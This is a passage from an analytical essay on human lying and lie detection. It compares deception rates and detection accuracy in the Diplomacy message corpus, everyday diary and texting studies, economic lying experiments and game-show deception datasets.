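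The 20% figure comes from only two games, and some of the 207 lies were part of the same attempt to deceive. Italy's eight-message defence of himself to Germany, for example, counts as eight missed lies, although Germany made only one misjudgement. The true rate for players like these could easily be several points higher or lower.

### Truth bias and the veracity effect

The communication researcher Timothy Levine measures truth bias as the share of messages that receivers judge to be honest, and he reports that it is above 50% in all his research. In the Diplomacy test games, receivers judged 2,309 of 2,475 messages (93%) to be honest.

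A strong truth bias makes people much better at recognising truths than lies. Levine, Park and McCornack (1999) named this gap the veracity effect. The Diplomacy receivers judged 94.5% of truthful messages correctly but only 20.3% of lies.

Peskov and colleagues connect the veracity effect to the nearly equal numbers of lies told and lies suspected. But the effect is about accuracy and doesn't predict that these totals will match. Receivers can suspect more or fewer lies than senders tell and still judge truths far more accurately than lies.

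The standard evidence on how well people detect lies is a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*. It combines results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Most experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, so guessing would have scored 50%.

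Paying people to spot lies doesn't seem to help much. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego each recorded one true and one false account of a news event. The researchers rewarded the students for being believed and online viewers for judging correctly. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but the viewers did little better than chance at telling them apart.

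### How accuracy depends on the base rate

Diplomacy players judged 88% of messages correctly and the people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis judged 54%, but the players weren't that much better at detecting lies. Most of the gap comes from the share of messages that were lies. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park described this dependence in what researchers call the Park-Levine model:

*A* = *A*ₜ × (1 − *p*) + *A*ₗ × *p*

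Here *A* is overall accuracy, *A*ₜ is accuracy on truths, *A*ₗ is accuracy on lies and *p* is the base rate of lies. If *A*ₜ and *A*ₗ stay the same, *A* changes linearly with *p*. It falls as *p* rises if people judge truths more accurately than lies, as they usually do.

For the Diplomacy receivers, *A*ₜ is 94.5% and *A*ₗ is 20.3%. The table shows the model's predictions for them, for Bond and DePaulo's average judge, and for someone who believes everything. The lowest base rate comes from *Should I Trust You?*, which counted the lies in the whole corpus.

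| Share of messages that are lies | Diplomacy receivers | Average judge in the meta-analysis | Believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (all twelve games) | 90.9% | 60.3% | 95.1% |
| 8.4% (test games) | 88.3% | 59.8% | 91.6% |
| 50% (typical experiment) | 57.4% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If half the messages had been lies, the Diplomacy players would have scored about 57%, close to the usual result. They would have beaten a player who believed every message only if more than about 21% of the messages had been lies.

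Overall accuracy slightly understates how well the players detected lies, though. In the meta-analysis, people called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to suspect a lie as a truth. The ratio for the Diplomacy receivers was 3.7. They suspected lies far less often, but their suspicions were much better evidence of a lie. This is plausible, since they knew the senders, could see the board and could ask other players, whereas people in the typical experiment judge a short statement from a stranger.

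The model assumes that receivers don't become warier as lies become more common. If they did, they would catch more lies but also wrongly suspect more truths. Players can notice that a game is full of betrayal, so the 57% helps interpret the 88% but doesn't predict how the same people would do in a more dishonest game.

### Why do players believe so much?

Levine (2014) explains truth bias with truth-default theory, according to which people normally presume others are honest without considering that they might be lying. He argues that this habit is adaptive because most of what people tell each other is true, so trust makes communication efficient despite an occasional deception. People start to doubt when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Under the theory, what a person says and the context matter more than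 how nervous he seems, which suits a game that people play by text.

A rival explanation does not assume that players trust by default. They may believe most messages because they know that most are true and have only weak clues to which ones are lies. If 8.4% of messages are lies, a warning sign makes a message more likely than not to be a lie only if the sign is at least eleven times as common in lies as in truths. Receivers' suspicions were only 3.7 times as common for lies as for truths, so by this standard they were too suspicious rather than too trusting. This standard is harsh for Diplomacy, where a player who believes a lie can lose their position, while doubting a true message often does less harm.

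Levine also thinks the default is adaptive because most messages are honest, so the two explanations predict much the same behaviour in Diplomacy. Experiments in which half the statements are lies may not separate them either. People in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis believed about 57% of what they heard, more than the half that was true, but they may have carried their everyday expectations into the laboratory. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the meta-analysis using truth-default theory and examines what the equal split between truths and lies implies for the results.

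The Diplomacy figures are consistent with the theory but are a weak test of it. Receivers believed 93% of the messages in the test games, even though every player had an obvious motive to lie and everyone knew it. This could count against the theory, because a known motive should prompt doubt. A defender can reasonably answer that a general motive is weak evidence against any particular message. McCornack and Levine found in 1990 that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but didn't eliminate it. With that answer, however, the theory could fit almost any level of trust above one half.

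How the labels were collected weakens the test further. Truth-default theory is about people who don't think about deception unless something prompts them, but the bot prompted receivers about every message, so a "truth" label records a prompted answer. Receivers may also have clicked "truth" out of habit, because the bonuses rewarded winning and successful lying but not catching liars. If they often did, as Germany may have with Italy's messages, the labels make them look more gullible than they were.

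Researchers also disagree about how distrust affects people's ability to detect lies. In the usual account, suspicion makes people better at spotting lies and worse at recognising truths, so their overall accuracy barely changes. Stel and colleagues (2020) found instead that distrustful people did worse than chance, and attributed this to greater reliance on false ideas about how liars behave. Levine objected that most such ideas don't help people detect lies but don't mislead them either, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance and no lower. Stel and colleagues replied that their results extend the earlier findings rather than contradict them. Diplomacy players' suspicions were clearly more accurate than chance, but the players had more evidence than a stranger's behaviour, so their results can't settle the dispute.

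### Which lies did players catch?

Peskov and colleagues compared the receivers with their best detection program, which used the earlier messages in the conversation and the difference in the two players' strength. The program caught 38 of the 207 lies in the test games and the receivers caught 42, but only ten lies were caught by both. Random picks of 38 and 42 lies would share about eight. The program and the receivers therefore seem to have relied on largely different cues.

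The ten lies that both caught tended to be specific. One sender wasn't sure of the receiver's plan but said he "might be able to support you to Munich". Five of the ten contain the word "support", which rarely appears in the other groups, but with so few messages this is only a hint.

Receivers caught 32 lies that the program missed. Peskov and colleagues explain that players could check a claim with others, while the program saw only one conversation. In their example, a player tells the receiver not to believe Turkey, denies having said "anything of the sort" and suggests that Turkey wants to cause trouble between them. The receiver could ask Turkey for his account.

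The program caught 28 lies that the players missed. Peskov and colleagues say that players tended to fall for promises of long-term alliance, long apologies and claims that another country was spreading disinformation. One sender apologised for an earlier betrayal and proposed working together to stop France from winning, and the receiver believed him. Austria also believed France's claim that he was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey. The program missed that lie when it saw only the message itself, but caught it when it also saw the preceding question, about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

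These descriptions are impressions from small groups of messages, and they overlap. In the denial about Turkey, the sender blames another country for spreading falsehoods. That is one of the themes that supposedly fools players, but the receiver caught the lie.

Both the receivers and the program missed the remaining 137 lies, two-thirds of the total. Many were bland. In one, sent in 1901, the first year of the game, the sender said he was considering an aggressive opening against England and would welcome support. Nothing in the message is suspicious, and the receiver had little past conduct to judge him by. Peskov and colleagues suggest that liars may protect themselves best by keeping their messages short and to the point.

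Receivers' suspicions are also hard to predict from the text. In the test games, no program scored an F1 above 15.5% at predicting them, compared with 11.8% for random guessing. Much of the suspicion probably came from things outside the message, such as what another player had said or how the sender had moved last turn.

### What does a suspected-lie rate measure?

Some messages that count as wrongly suspected in the corpus, such as Germany's joke about lagers, were not misjudged. A receiver may also be predicting what the sender will do rather than judging whether he means it. In the later games with Cicero, where people were again poor at spotting lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a human France who agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved there. If Germany had marked that promise as a lie, it would have counted as a false alarm, even though doubting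 the promise would have kept him from relying on it.

Levine's definition of deception raises a similar problem because it allows that a sender may also deceive himself, or may realise that a message was deceptive only after completing it. The sender's label misses self-deception and any realisation that comes after he has labelled the message. If a receiver suspects such a message, the corpus counts the suspicion as wrong even though the message is deceptive by Levine's definition.

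Even if every label were correct, the share of messages that receivers suspect would say little about how often senders lie. If receivers suspect a share *r* of lies and a share *f* of truthful messages, and a share *p* of messages are lies, the suspected-lie rate is

*s* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

In the test games, the suspected-lie rate *s* was 6.7%, with 1.7 percentage points coming from lies and 5.0 from truthful messages. If senders had lied twice as often and receivers had been just as wary, *s* would have risen only to 7.9%. It would have risen by the same amount with no change in lying if receivers had suspected 6.8% of truthful messages instead of 5.5%. The suspected-lie rate therefore mostly measures how wary receivers are of truthful messages.

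Wariness also varies between groups of players. Receivers in the training games suspected about 4.3% of messages, or up to 4.8% if a tenth of the messages had no label. If they had suspected truthful messages as often as receivers in the test games did, they would have suspected at least 5.2% of messages, even if they had caught no lies.

A researcher who knew *r* and *f* could in principle calculate the lie rate from the suspicion rate, since *p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). With the test-game figures, this gives the true lie rate of 8.4%. But an estimate of *f* that was one percentage point too low, at 4.5%, would give a lie rate of about 14%, and one that was a point too high, at 6.5%, would give about 1.5%. Estimating *f* this precisely requires knowing which messages were truthful, in which case the researcher could count the lies directly.

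## How often do people lie outside strategy games?

A lie rate of 5% can be high or low for people, depending on the denominator. Players in the Diplomacy corpus told an average of ten lies per game, or about one every three days if a game lasts a month. American adults report telling more than one lie a day. Measured per message, lying in Diplomacy looks much more like lying in ordinary conversation. In some experiments that give people a single chance to profit from a lie, more than half take it.

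### Lies per day and per conversation

In *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), 77 college students and 70 members of the local community kept diaries for a week. They recorded every social interaction of ten minutes or more and every lie they told, even in shorter interactions. The instructions defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, including with gestures or literal truths, but excluded saying "fine" in reply to a routine "How are you?"

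The students averaged 1.96 lies a day, or 0.31 per interaction, and the community members averaged 0.97 a day, or 0.20 per interaction. Other researchers often restate the per-interaction ratios as percentages. For example, Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) write that people lie in 20 to 31 percent of their social interactions. The true percentages could be lower, because one interaction can contain several lies.

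Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, also object that the diaries included short interactions only if they contained a lie. About a tenth of the lies came from interactions of ten minutes or less, so leaving those interactions out would lower the ratio only slightly. But including the many brief, honest interactions could lower it a lot.

The diaries also show that over the week, students lied to 38% of the people they talked to one on one, and community members lied to 30%.

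Most of these lies were minor, such as one participant telling a woman that her muffins were the best ever. People lied about twice as often for their own benefit as for someone else's, but more often to gain esteem or avoid embarrassment than for material advantage. By contrast, a Diplomacy player who flatters an ally usually wants military support in return.

### A few people tell many of the lies

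Serota and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, placing the question among consumer-product questions in an online survey. The mean was 1.65 lies, in line with the diaries, but 59.9% of respondents reported none. Half of the reported lies came from 5.3% of respondents, and 22.7% came from the top 1%.

A one-day survey exaggerates the divide between liars and honest people, because someone who lies twice a week will report no lies on most days. Serota and colleagues reanalysed DePaulo's student diaries and found that 76 of the 77 students had lied at least once during the week. The seven most frequent liars told 26% of the lies, which is still uneven but much less so than in the survey.

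Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) followed 632 people for 91 days to separate habitual liars from people having a bad day. They recorded 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day if everyone reported every day. According to UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024), about three-quarters of participants told between zero and two lies a day, while the top 1% averaged 17. UAB News (2021) reports that about 6% averaged more than six a day, so these roughly 38 people told at least 18% of all the lies. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes explained the rest.

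The same pattern has turned up elsewhere. Levine lists replications among teenagers and in Britain, South Korea and Japan.

If lying in Diplomacy is similarly uneven, a few players raise the average, and the typical player marks fewer than 5% of their messages as lies. The corpus has so few players that adding or removing a handful of frequent liars could noticeably change its lie rate.

### Lies per text message

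Text messages are the closest everyday match to Diplomacy messages, since they are private, written and easy to count. *Butler Lies From Both Sides* (Reynolds, Smith and colleagues, 2013) recruited 82 pairs of students, nearly all friends. Each student copied the last 15 texts they had sent to the other and rated how deceptive each was. The other student then rated the same messages. As in the Diplomacy corpus, both sides judged each message, but the students did so afterwards, not while texting.

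Senders marked 239 of the 2,341 messages as deceptive. The researchers reclassified 20 of these as honest because they were clearly jokes or conventions, such as "lol" from someone who wasn't laughing. That left 219 lies, or 9.4%. A 2018 study by David Markowitz and Jeff Hancock, cited in Markowitz (2022), found a rate of 7.1% in mobile dating conversations (131 of 1,840 messages).

Nearly half of the lies between friends were "butler lies", which people tell to arrange, avoid or end contact with someone. One student texted that he was walking in the upstairs door when he was still about 50 yards away. Senders lied in 21.7% of the messages about such arrangements but in only 6.2% of the others, so the overall rate depends on how many messages are about these arrangements. The 6.2% falls within the range for different parts of the Diplomacy corpus (4.5% to 8.4%), so Diplomacy players don't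 seem unusually dishonest per message.

The 91-day study supports the same conclusion. Lies made up 7% of participants' total communication, or about 5.6% excluding the fifth of lies that were jokes or pranks. The comparison with written messages is only rough, because these figures cover all communication, most of it spoken.

Friends were also about as bad at spotting lies as Diplomacy players. They suspected 192 messages and judged 2,024 of the 2,341 correctly, which leaves 317 errors. If they caught *C* of the 219 lies, they missed 219 − *C* and wrongly suspected 192 − *C* truthful messages. These errors add up to 317, so *C* = 47. The friends caught 21% of the lies, and 24% of their suspicions were right. In the Diplomacy test games, the figures were 20% and 25%. Such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the low catch rate in Diplomacy isn't specific to the game.

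Lying by text is also uneven across people. *Everyday deception or prolific liars?* (Reynolds, Hancock and colleagues, 2013) found that most people lied infrequently in their texts while a few told many lies. Madeline Smith and colleagues (2014) had people look through their 30 most recent texts, and 23% found no deceptive ones. If every text had an independent 10% chance of being deceptive, only about 4% of people (0.9^30) would have found none.

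### One chance to lie

Diaries and message counts include many occasions when people had no reason to lie. Economists avoid this problem by giving everyone in an experiment the same reason to lie. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) paired participants as sender and receiver in a game where only the sender knew how much each of two options would pay. The sender told the receiver which option would earn the receiver more money, and could lie. The receiver then chose an option.

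Gneezy varied what a successful lie would gain the sender and cost the receiver. In a separate experiment, he let participants choose the split themselves, so that they could take the extra money without lying:

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Took the gain when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

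Senders lied more when they had more to gain, and less when the lie would cost the receiver more. In every version, fewer people lied to get the money than took it when they could do so without lying. Many people therefore seem to dislike lying itself, apart from the harm it does. Lying would usually have paid, since 78% of receivers followed the message.

The lie rate in this game tripled when only the payoffs changed, so there is no single human lie rate per opportunity. We also can't calculate such a rate for Diplomacy, because nobody has counted how many messages gave the sender something to gain by lying. If one message in four did, a 5% lie rate would mean players lied at 20% of their opportunities.

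### Inferring lies from dice

Gneezy could see which senders lied. Fischbacher and Heusi designed a task in which nobody can see this, and published the final version in 2013 as *Lies in Disguise*. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received that number of Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. A group of honest people would report each number about 16.7% of the time. These are the reports of 389 participants:

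| Reported roll | Payment in francs | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 35.0% |

Fours and fives together made up 28.9 percentage points more of the reports than they would have if everyone had been honest. Ignoring chance variation in the rolls, at least 28.9% of the reports must have been false. The true figure could be higher, because some lies may not show in the totals. If one person rolled a one and claimed a two, and another rolled a two and claimed a four, the number of twos would stay the same.

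Nobody had a financial reason to claim a six falsely, so the people who reported one had presumably rolled it. They made up 6.4% of participants, but about 16.7% should have rolled a six, so about 39% of the people who rolled one reported it. Fischbacher and his co-author take this as the share of people who are fully honest, and estimate that about 20% lie as much as they can. The surplus of fours shows that others lie without claiming the maximum, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious.

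The method's advantage is that it doesn't depend on liars to confess. But researchers can't tell which reports were lies, since anyone who reported a five may have rolled one. They therefore can't use the method to study how liars write or whom they fool.

Later experiments with tasks of this kind mostly found less lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that, on average, people took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying. Participants in *Lies in Disguise* took about 41%. Their average payment was 3.52 francs, while honest reports would have averaged 2.50 and maximal lying would have paid 5. Neither percentage is a lie rate, because a few people who lie as much as possible can raise the average payment as much as many who exaggerate slightly.

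*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, including sender-receiver games and die-roll tasks. It found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and evidence of publication bias in most measures. Both findings are reasons not to treat a laboratory rate as a measure of how often people lie in ordinary life when they have the chance.

### Telling the truth in order to deceive

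In Gneezy's game, a sender who expects the receiver to distrust him can deceive by telling the truth. He truthfully says that option A is better for the receiver, expecting the receiver to choose B, which pays the sender more. In *Deception through Telling the Truth?!* (2009), Matthias Sutter had senders play a game of this kind and asked what they expected the receiver to do. Many senders who told the truth expected the receiver not to follow their message, and Sutter argued that this counts as deception.

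A count of false statements misses these cases. It can also include senders who weren't trying to deceive, because a sender who expects to be disbelieved may send a false message to steer the receiver towards the option that is better for the receiver. The 17% to 52% of senders who lied in Gneezy's game are therefore not exactly the same people as those who tried to deceive.

A Diplomacy player whom nobody trusts anymore could also mislead others by announcing his real plan and expecting them not to believe it. He would mark the message as truthful under the definition of lying he was given, but diary-keepers, who used a broader definition, would have recorded it as a lie.

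### The rates side by side

The table lists the main figures. The rates for the sender-receiver game and the die-roll task are shares of people, each of whom had one chance to lie.

| Setting | Denominator | Lie rate | Stakes | Was lying permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy corpus | Messages | 4.9% | Position in a long game, small cash prizes | Yes, by the rules |
| Texts between friends (Reynolds and colleagues) | Messages | 9.4% | Mostly minor and social | No explicit permission |
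| Mobile dating (Markowitz and Hancock) | Messages | 7.1% | A possible date | No explicit permission |
| Student diaries (DePaulo and colleagues) | Days; interactions | 1.96 a day; 0.31 per interaction | Mostly minor and social | No explicit permission |
| Community diaries (DePaulo and colleagues) | Days; interactions | 0.97 a day; 0.20 per interaction | Mostly minor and social | No explicit permission |
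| US survey (Serota and colleagues) | Days | 1.65 a day | Everyday life | No explicit permission |
| Sender-receiver game (Gneezy) | Opportunities | 17% to 52% | $1 to $10 | The game offered a false message as an option |
| Die-roll task (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi) | Opportunities | At least 29% | Up to 5 francs | No, but nobody could check |

### How many lies do people leave out?

The diary, survey and message figures depend on people reporting their own lies. To make this easier, DePaulo and colleagues kept participants anonymous and let them write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie. At the end, the students estimated that they had recorded 89% of their lies, and the community members 92%. If these estimates are right, the averages rise only to about 2.2 lies a day for students and 1.1 for community members. But DePaulo and colleagues suspect that people also forgot some lies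 and didn't notice others, and the estimates can't include those.

The procedure also affects how many lies people report. Serota and colleagues describe two small studies by George and Robb, in which participants kept diaries on handheld computers. In the first, participants recorded interactions of at least ten minutes and reported 0.59 lies a day. In the second, the minimum was five minutes and they reported 0.90. Participants in both studies were told to report every lie, however short the interaction, so those in the second may have reported more only because they were prompted more often.

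Serota and Levine (2014) defend self-reports of lying by citing evidence that the reports correlate with other measures of lying. This shows that people who report more lies do tend to lie more, but the totals could still be wrong, because the correlation would be just as strong if everyone left out half of their lies.

Asking people about each message as they send it reduces forgetting. For *People, Place and Time*, Smith, Birnholtz and colleagues built a texting app that asked after each message whether it was deceptive, and analysed a week of messages from 54 people. The rate of lying rose late at night. The Diplomacy bot asked even earlier, and the players had less reason to hide their lies. The students in *Butler Lies From Both Sides*, by contrast, knew that their friends were about to read the messages they entered. Everyday rates therefore probably understate lying by more than the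 Diplomacy rate does.

### Does permission to lie lead to more lying?

Students lied to their friends about twice as often per message as Diplomacy players lied to each other, even though the game allows lying and so removes much of the blame for it. This doesn't mean that permission has no effect, because Diplomacy players had a narrower definition of lying and needed their allies to trust them, and both would lower their lie rate. Permission could have raised lying substantially and still left the rate at 5%.

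Written records may also restrain Diplomacy players. In Hancock's 2004 diary study, 28 students recorded the lies they told in different media. According to the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, they told the most lies per interaction by phone and the fewest by email, which leaves a record and doesn't demand an immediate reply. A Diplomacy player who lies in writing also leaves a record that others can share, as England did by forwarding Italy's messages to Germany.

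Laboratory games remove most of these restraints on lying. A sender in Gneezy's experiment sent one message to a stranger who could not retaliate. In Diplomacy, however, a player who lies in the spring turn may need the same person's army in the fall.

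## Which other games record both the speaker's intention and the listener's belief?

Few collections of lies record what the listener believed. The study of text messages between friends does, but those messages weren't part of a game. Three games come close to the Diplomacy design, and a fourth records only the speaker's side.

In the Columbia interview game, two strangers take turns interviewing each other, and each lies about half of their biographical details. *Cross-Cultural Production and Detection of Deception from Speech* (Levitan, An and colleagues, 2015) describes recordings of 139 pairs. In Box of Lies, a segment of an American talk show, a player describes a hidden object and the opponent guesses whether the description is true. *Box of Lies* (Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2019) annotates 25 videos of the segment.

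In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) transcribed 150 sessions of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and four judges vote for the real one. In *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset*, Rodriguez Diaz, Aspandi and colleagues (2021) filmed 19 students playing a card game that rewards lying about one's cards.

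| Game | Who labels the lies | Unit labelled | Does the speaker choose to lie? | What the listener records | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | The sender | Message | Yes | Truth or lie, for each message | 4.9% |
| Columbia interviews | The speaker, using answers prepared in advance | Phrase and answer | No | Truth or lie for each answer, with a confidence score | 50% of answers, 40% of speech segments |
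| Box of Lies | Researchers who know what the object is | Utterance and round | Yes | One guess per round | 82% of utterances, about half of rounds |
| To Tell the Truth | The rules | Contestant | No | A vote for one of three contestants | 67% of contestants |
| Card game | Researchers who can see the cards | Statement | Yes, within limits set by the cards | Nothing in the dataset | 41% of statements |

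### Chosen and imposed lies

Each participant in the Columbia game first answered 24 questions truthfully, then invented false answers to 12 that the experimenters had picked. The lies had to be far from the truth, so a false birthplace, for example, had to be somewhere the participant had never visited. Interviewees earned $1 for each lie the interviewer believed and lost $1 for each one the interviewer caught. Interviewers won $1 for each correct judgement and lost $1 for each wrong one.

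Participants therefore chose which lie to tell but not whether to tell one. If the experimenters had asked the same people for six false answers instead of 12, the share of lies would have been 25%. Because the experimenters set the share of lies, it can't serve as a baseline for how often people choose to lie.

The rules of To Tell the Truth also fix the share of impostors at two-thirds. Two contestants are impostors, and the third, the real person, must answer truthfully. But the three contestants shared $250 for every wrong vote, so the real person also wanted the judges to fail and may have been trying to deceive them. Hazra and Majumder find that real contestants often resort to half-truths, and give the example of one who never says what paint they use, even after repeated questions.

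Velutharambath and Klinger (2023), in *UNIDECOR*, which merges 14 deception datasets, describe Box of Lies players as allowed to lie, although Hazra and Majumder list it among the games that assign people to lie. Even if players choose freely, the share of descriptions that are lies doesn't measure their honesty, because a true description is also an attempt to fool the opponent. Suppose a player lies with probability *q* and that lies and truths sound equally convincing. An opponent who knows *q* can be right with probability max(*q*, 1 − *q*) by always guessing the more common answer. This probability is lowest when *q* is one half, so a player who wants to win should lie about half the time, however honest they are in other settings.

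In the card game, a player puts cards face down and announces the number on them. The next player either challenges the claim or accepts it and adds cards, claiming they have the same number. A player who accepts without holding any cards of that number has to lie, so the 41% lie rate (170 of 417 statements) depends partly on the deal. To measure how often players chose to lie, someone would have to count the turns on which they could have told the truth, perhaps from the films of their hands.

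These films can't show whether the next player believed the claim. A challenge suggests disbelief, but a player with no matching cards may challenge to avoid lying. A player who doubts the claim may accept it because a wrong challenge means picking up the cards. Rodriguez Diaz and colleagues list face images and truth labels in their dataset, but they also don't list challenges.

### What the labels are attached to

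Columbia interviewees pressed a "T" or "F" key after each phrase, on a keyboard the interviewer couldn't see. They marked 59.9% of their speech segments as true, although half of their answers were lies. One likely reason is that a false answer can contain true phrases. Truthful answers may also have been longer.

The Diplomacy players followed the opposite rule and marked a whole message as a lie if any part of it was deceptive. If they had labelled phrases instead, their lie rate would probably have been below 5%.

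*The Columbia X-Cultural Deception Corpus* distinguishes the "local truth" of each phrase from the truth of the whole answer, which the questionnaire determines in advance. Interviewers gave only one judgement per answer, so the corpus doesn't show which phrases they doubted, and their judgements can be compared directly only with the answer-level label.

The figures for Box of Lies need even more care. Soldner and colleagues coded everything as deceptive unless the words accurately described the object, because a player's general aim is to deceive. One of their examples of deception is the question "Ever heard of a boy band called Backstreet Boys?" So the 862 deceptive and 187 truthful utterances that Rodriguez Diaz and colleagues list for the dataset don't mean that players lied more than four times out of five.

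Parts of descriptions were also labelled separately. If a player describes a red lobster on a plate as a green one, the whole round counts as deceptive, but only the behaviour accompanying the word "green" is labelled deceptive. The deceptive share falls to about half when rounds are counted instead of utterances.

The merged collection again has different numbers for Box of Lies, with 400 deceptive and 101 truthful utterances. The original paper gives 394 and 101 for the guests alone, so the collection probably leaves out the host, Jimmy Fallon, who produced more than half of the utterances.

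To Tell the Truth has only a role label for each contestant, but no record of which statements were false. An impostor who knows the subject can answer many questions correctly. A judge who votes for him has accepted his claim to be the real person, but may have doubted several of his answers.

### How well did the listeners do?

Researchers can still measure how well listeners detect lies when the share of lies is imposed. They can calculate the percentage of lies and the percentage of truths that listeners suspected, and neither depends directly on how common lies were.

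The published figures for Box of Lies contradict each other. Soldner and colleagues write that 39 of the 68 rounds were deceptive and 29 truthful. They also report that listeners caught 24% of lies, recognised 79% of truths and were right 56% of the time overall. But with 39 lies and 29 truths, listeners would have been right only about 47% of the time. The whole table of scores, including the separate rows for host and guests, is consistent only with 29 deceptive rounds and 39 truthful ones.

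Soldner and colleagues may have swapped the counts in the text. If so, listeners caught 7 of 29 lies and wrongly suspected 8 of 39 truths, which fits the truth bias they describe. If they instead swapped the "lie" and "truth" headings in the table, listeners caught 31 of 39 lies but also suspected 22 of 29 truths, which is the opposite of truth bias. Either way, listeners guessed correctly 38 times out of 68 and suspected lies hardly more often than truths.

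In To Tell the Truth, the judges picked the real contestant 41.3% of the time (40.0% in another table of the same paper), against 33.3% by chance. To compare this with the other games, we can treat a vote for one contestant as suspicion of the other two. The judges then suspected the real contestant in 58.7% of votes. Those wrong votes were split between two impostors, so the average impostor was picked in 29.3% of votes and suspected in the other 70.7%.

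Two measures allow for the different base rates. The first is the accuracy that the Park-Levine model predicts if half of the statements are lies. The second, *d*′, comes from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of lies suspected) − *z*(share of truths suspected)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A listener who suspects lies and truths equally often has a *d*′ of zero. If the theory's assumptions hold, *d*′ stays the same when a listener becomes more suspicious of everything.

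| Listeners | Lies suspected | Truths suspected | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if half were lies | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy test games | 20% | 5.5% | 88% | 57% | 0.8 |
| To Tell the Truth | 71% | 59% | 41% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Average judge in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis | 47% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Box of Lies | 24% or 79% | 21% or 76% | 56% | 52% | 0.1 |

The reported accuracies range from 41% to 88%, but with equal numbers of lies and truths they would all be between 52% and 57%. Most of the apparent difference between these listeners comes from the base rates and the number of options they had.

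The Diplomacy players score much higher on *d*′. The equal-numbers measure doesn't show this because they rarely suspected anyone, which greatly lowers accuracy when half of the statements are lies. Their lead comes from only two games, though, and the estimate for Box of Lies is even less reliable. With 68 guesses, the gap of about four percentage points between lies and truths could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

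Seeing and hearing the speaker didn't make the television judges very accurate. In one session, all four judges missed the real contestant, partly because the impostors had a swimmer's tan and an athletic build. In another, all four identified a driving champion, whose Southern accent fitted the facts the host had read out. GPT-4, working only from the transcripts, found the real contestant in 59 of 150 sessions, about three fewer than a judge of average accuracy would have found.

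### Are good lie detectors just suspicious?

Levitan and colleagues don't report the Columbia interviewers' average accuracy at detecting lies, but they do report how success at detection correlated with other traits. People who were better at detecting lies were also slightly better at telling them. The correlation was weak (0.13), so one ability accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

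Skill at detecting lies may be linked to skill at deceiving only because suspicious people lie slightly better. Interviewers who were better at detecting lies also called more of their partners' answers lies, whether or not they were (a correlation of 0.74). This would be hard to explain if detection skill meant overall accuracy, because half of the answers were true and indiscriminate suspicion would not improve it. The researchers probably measured the share of lies caught, which rises automatically with suspicion. An interviewer who called all 24 answers lies would catch every lie but earn nothing, since the 12 correct judgements would cancel out the 12 mistakes. The tendency to call answers lies also had a correlation of 0.13 with skill at deceiving.

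More confident interviewers did slightly worse. Levitan and colleagues suggest that unsure interviewers ask more follow-up questions and so get more evidence, though they hadn't yet tested this.

The same research group had earlier used outside judges instead of interviewers. *Distinguishing Deceptive from Non-Deceptive Speech* (Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues, 2005) used interviews in which speakers reported when they were lying. The 32 speakers thought the researchers were looking for people who fitted the profile of a top entrepreneur, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CSC Deceptive Speech* (2013). The human judges' average accuracy was 58.2% according to the summary of a lecture on VideoLectures, and 58.7% according to Levitan and colleagues. Neither figure can go in the table above without separate results for truths and lies.

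Chen, Levitan and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, later built LieCatcher, a game in which raters judge recorded interviews. The game adds a listener's label to an existing corpus without new interviews, but the raters can't ask a follow-up question, and the speaker was trying to convince someone else. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected newer data on freely chosen lies, with labels for both the speaker's intention and the listener's belief, in Diplomacy games between people and Cicero.

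Even good accuracy figures for lies people were told to tell may not carry over to lies they chose to tell. A Diplomacy player can wait for a moment when a lie is likely to work and pick a partner likely to believe it. A Columbia interviewee has to lie about his father's job because the answer sheet requires it, even if he knows nothing about the job he has invented. Imposed lies should therefore be easier to catch.

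Unlike Diplomacy players, listeners in the television and Columbia games also had a specific rate of lying to expect. The television judges knew that exactly two of the three contestants were impostors. Columbia participants had been told to lie in half of their own answers, so they could expect the same from their partners.

### What "deceptive" means in 14 datasets

UNIDECOR merges its 14 datasets into one corpus with a single label, truthful or deceptive. These are some of the things the label stands for:

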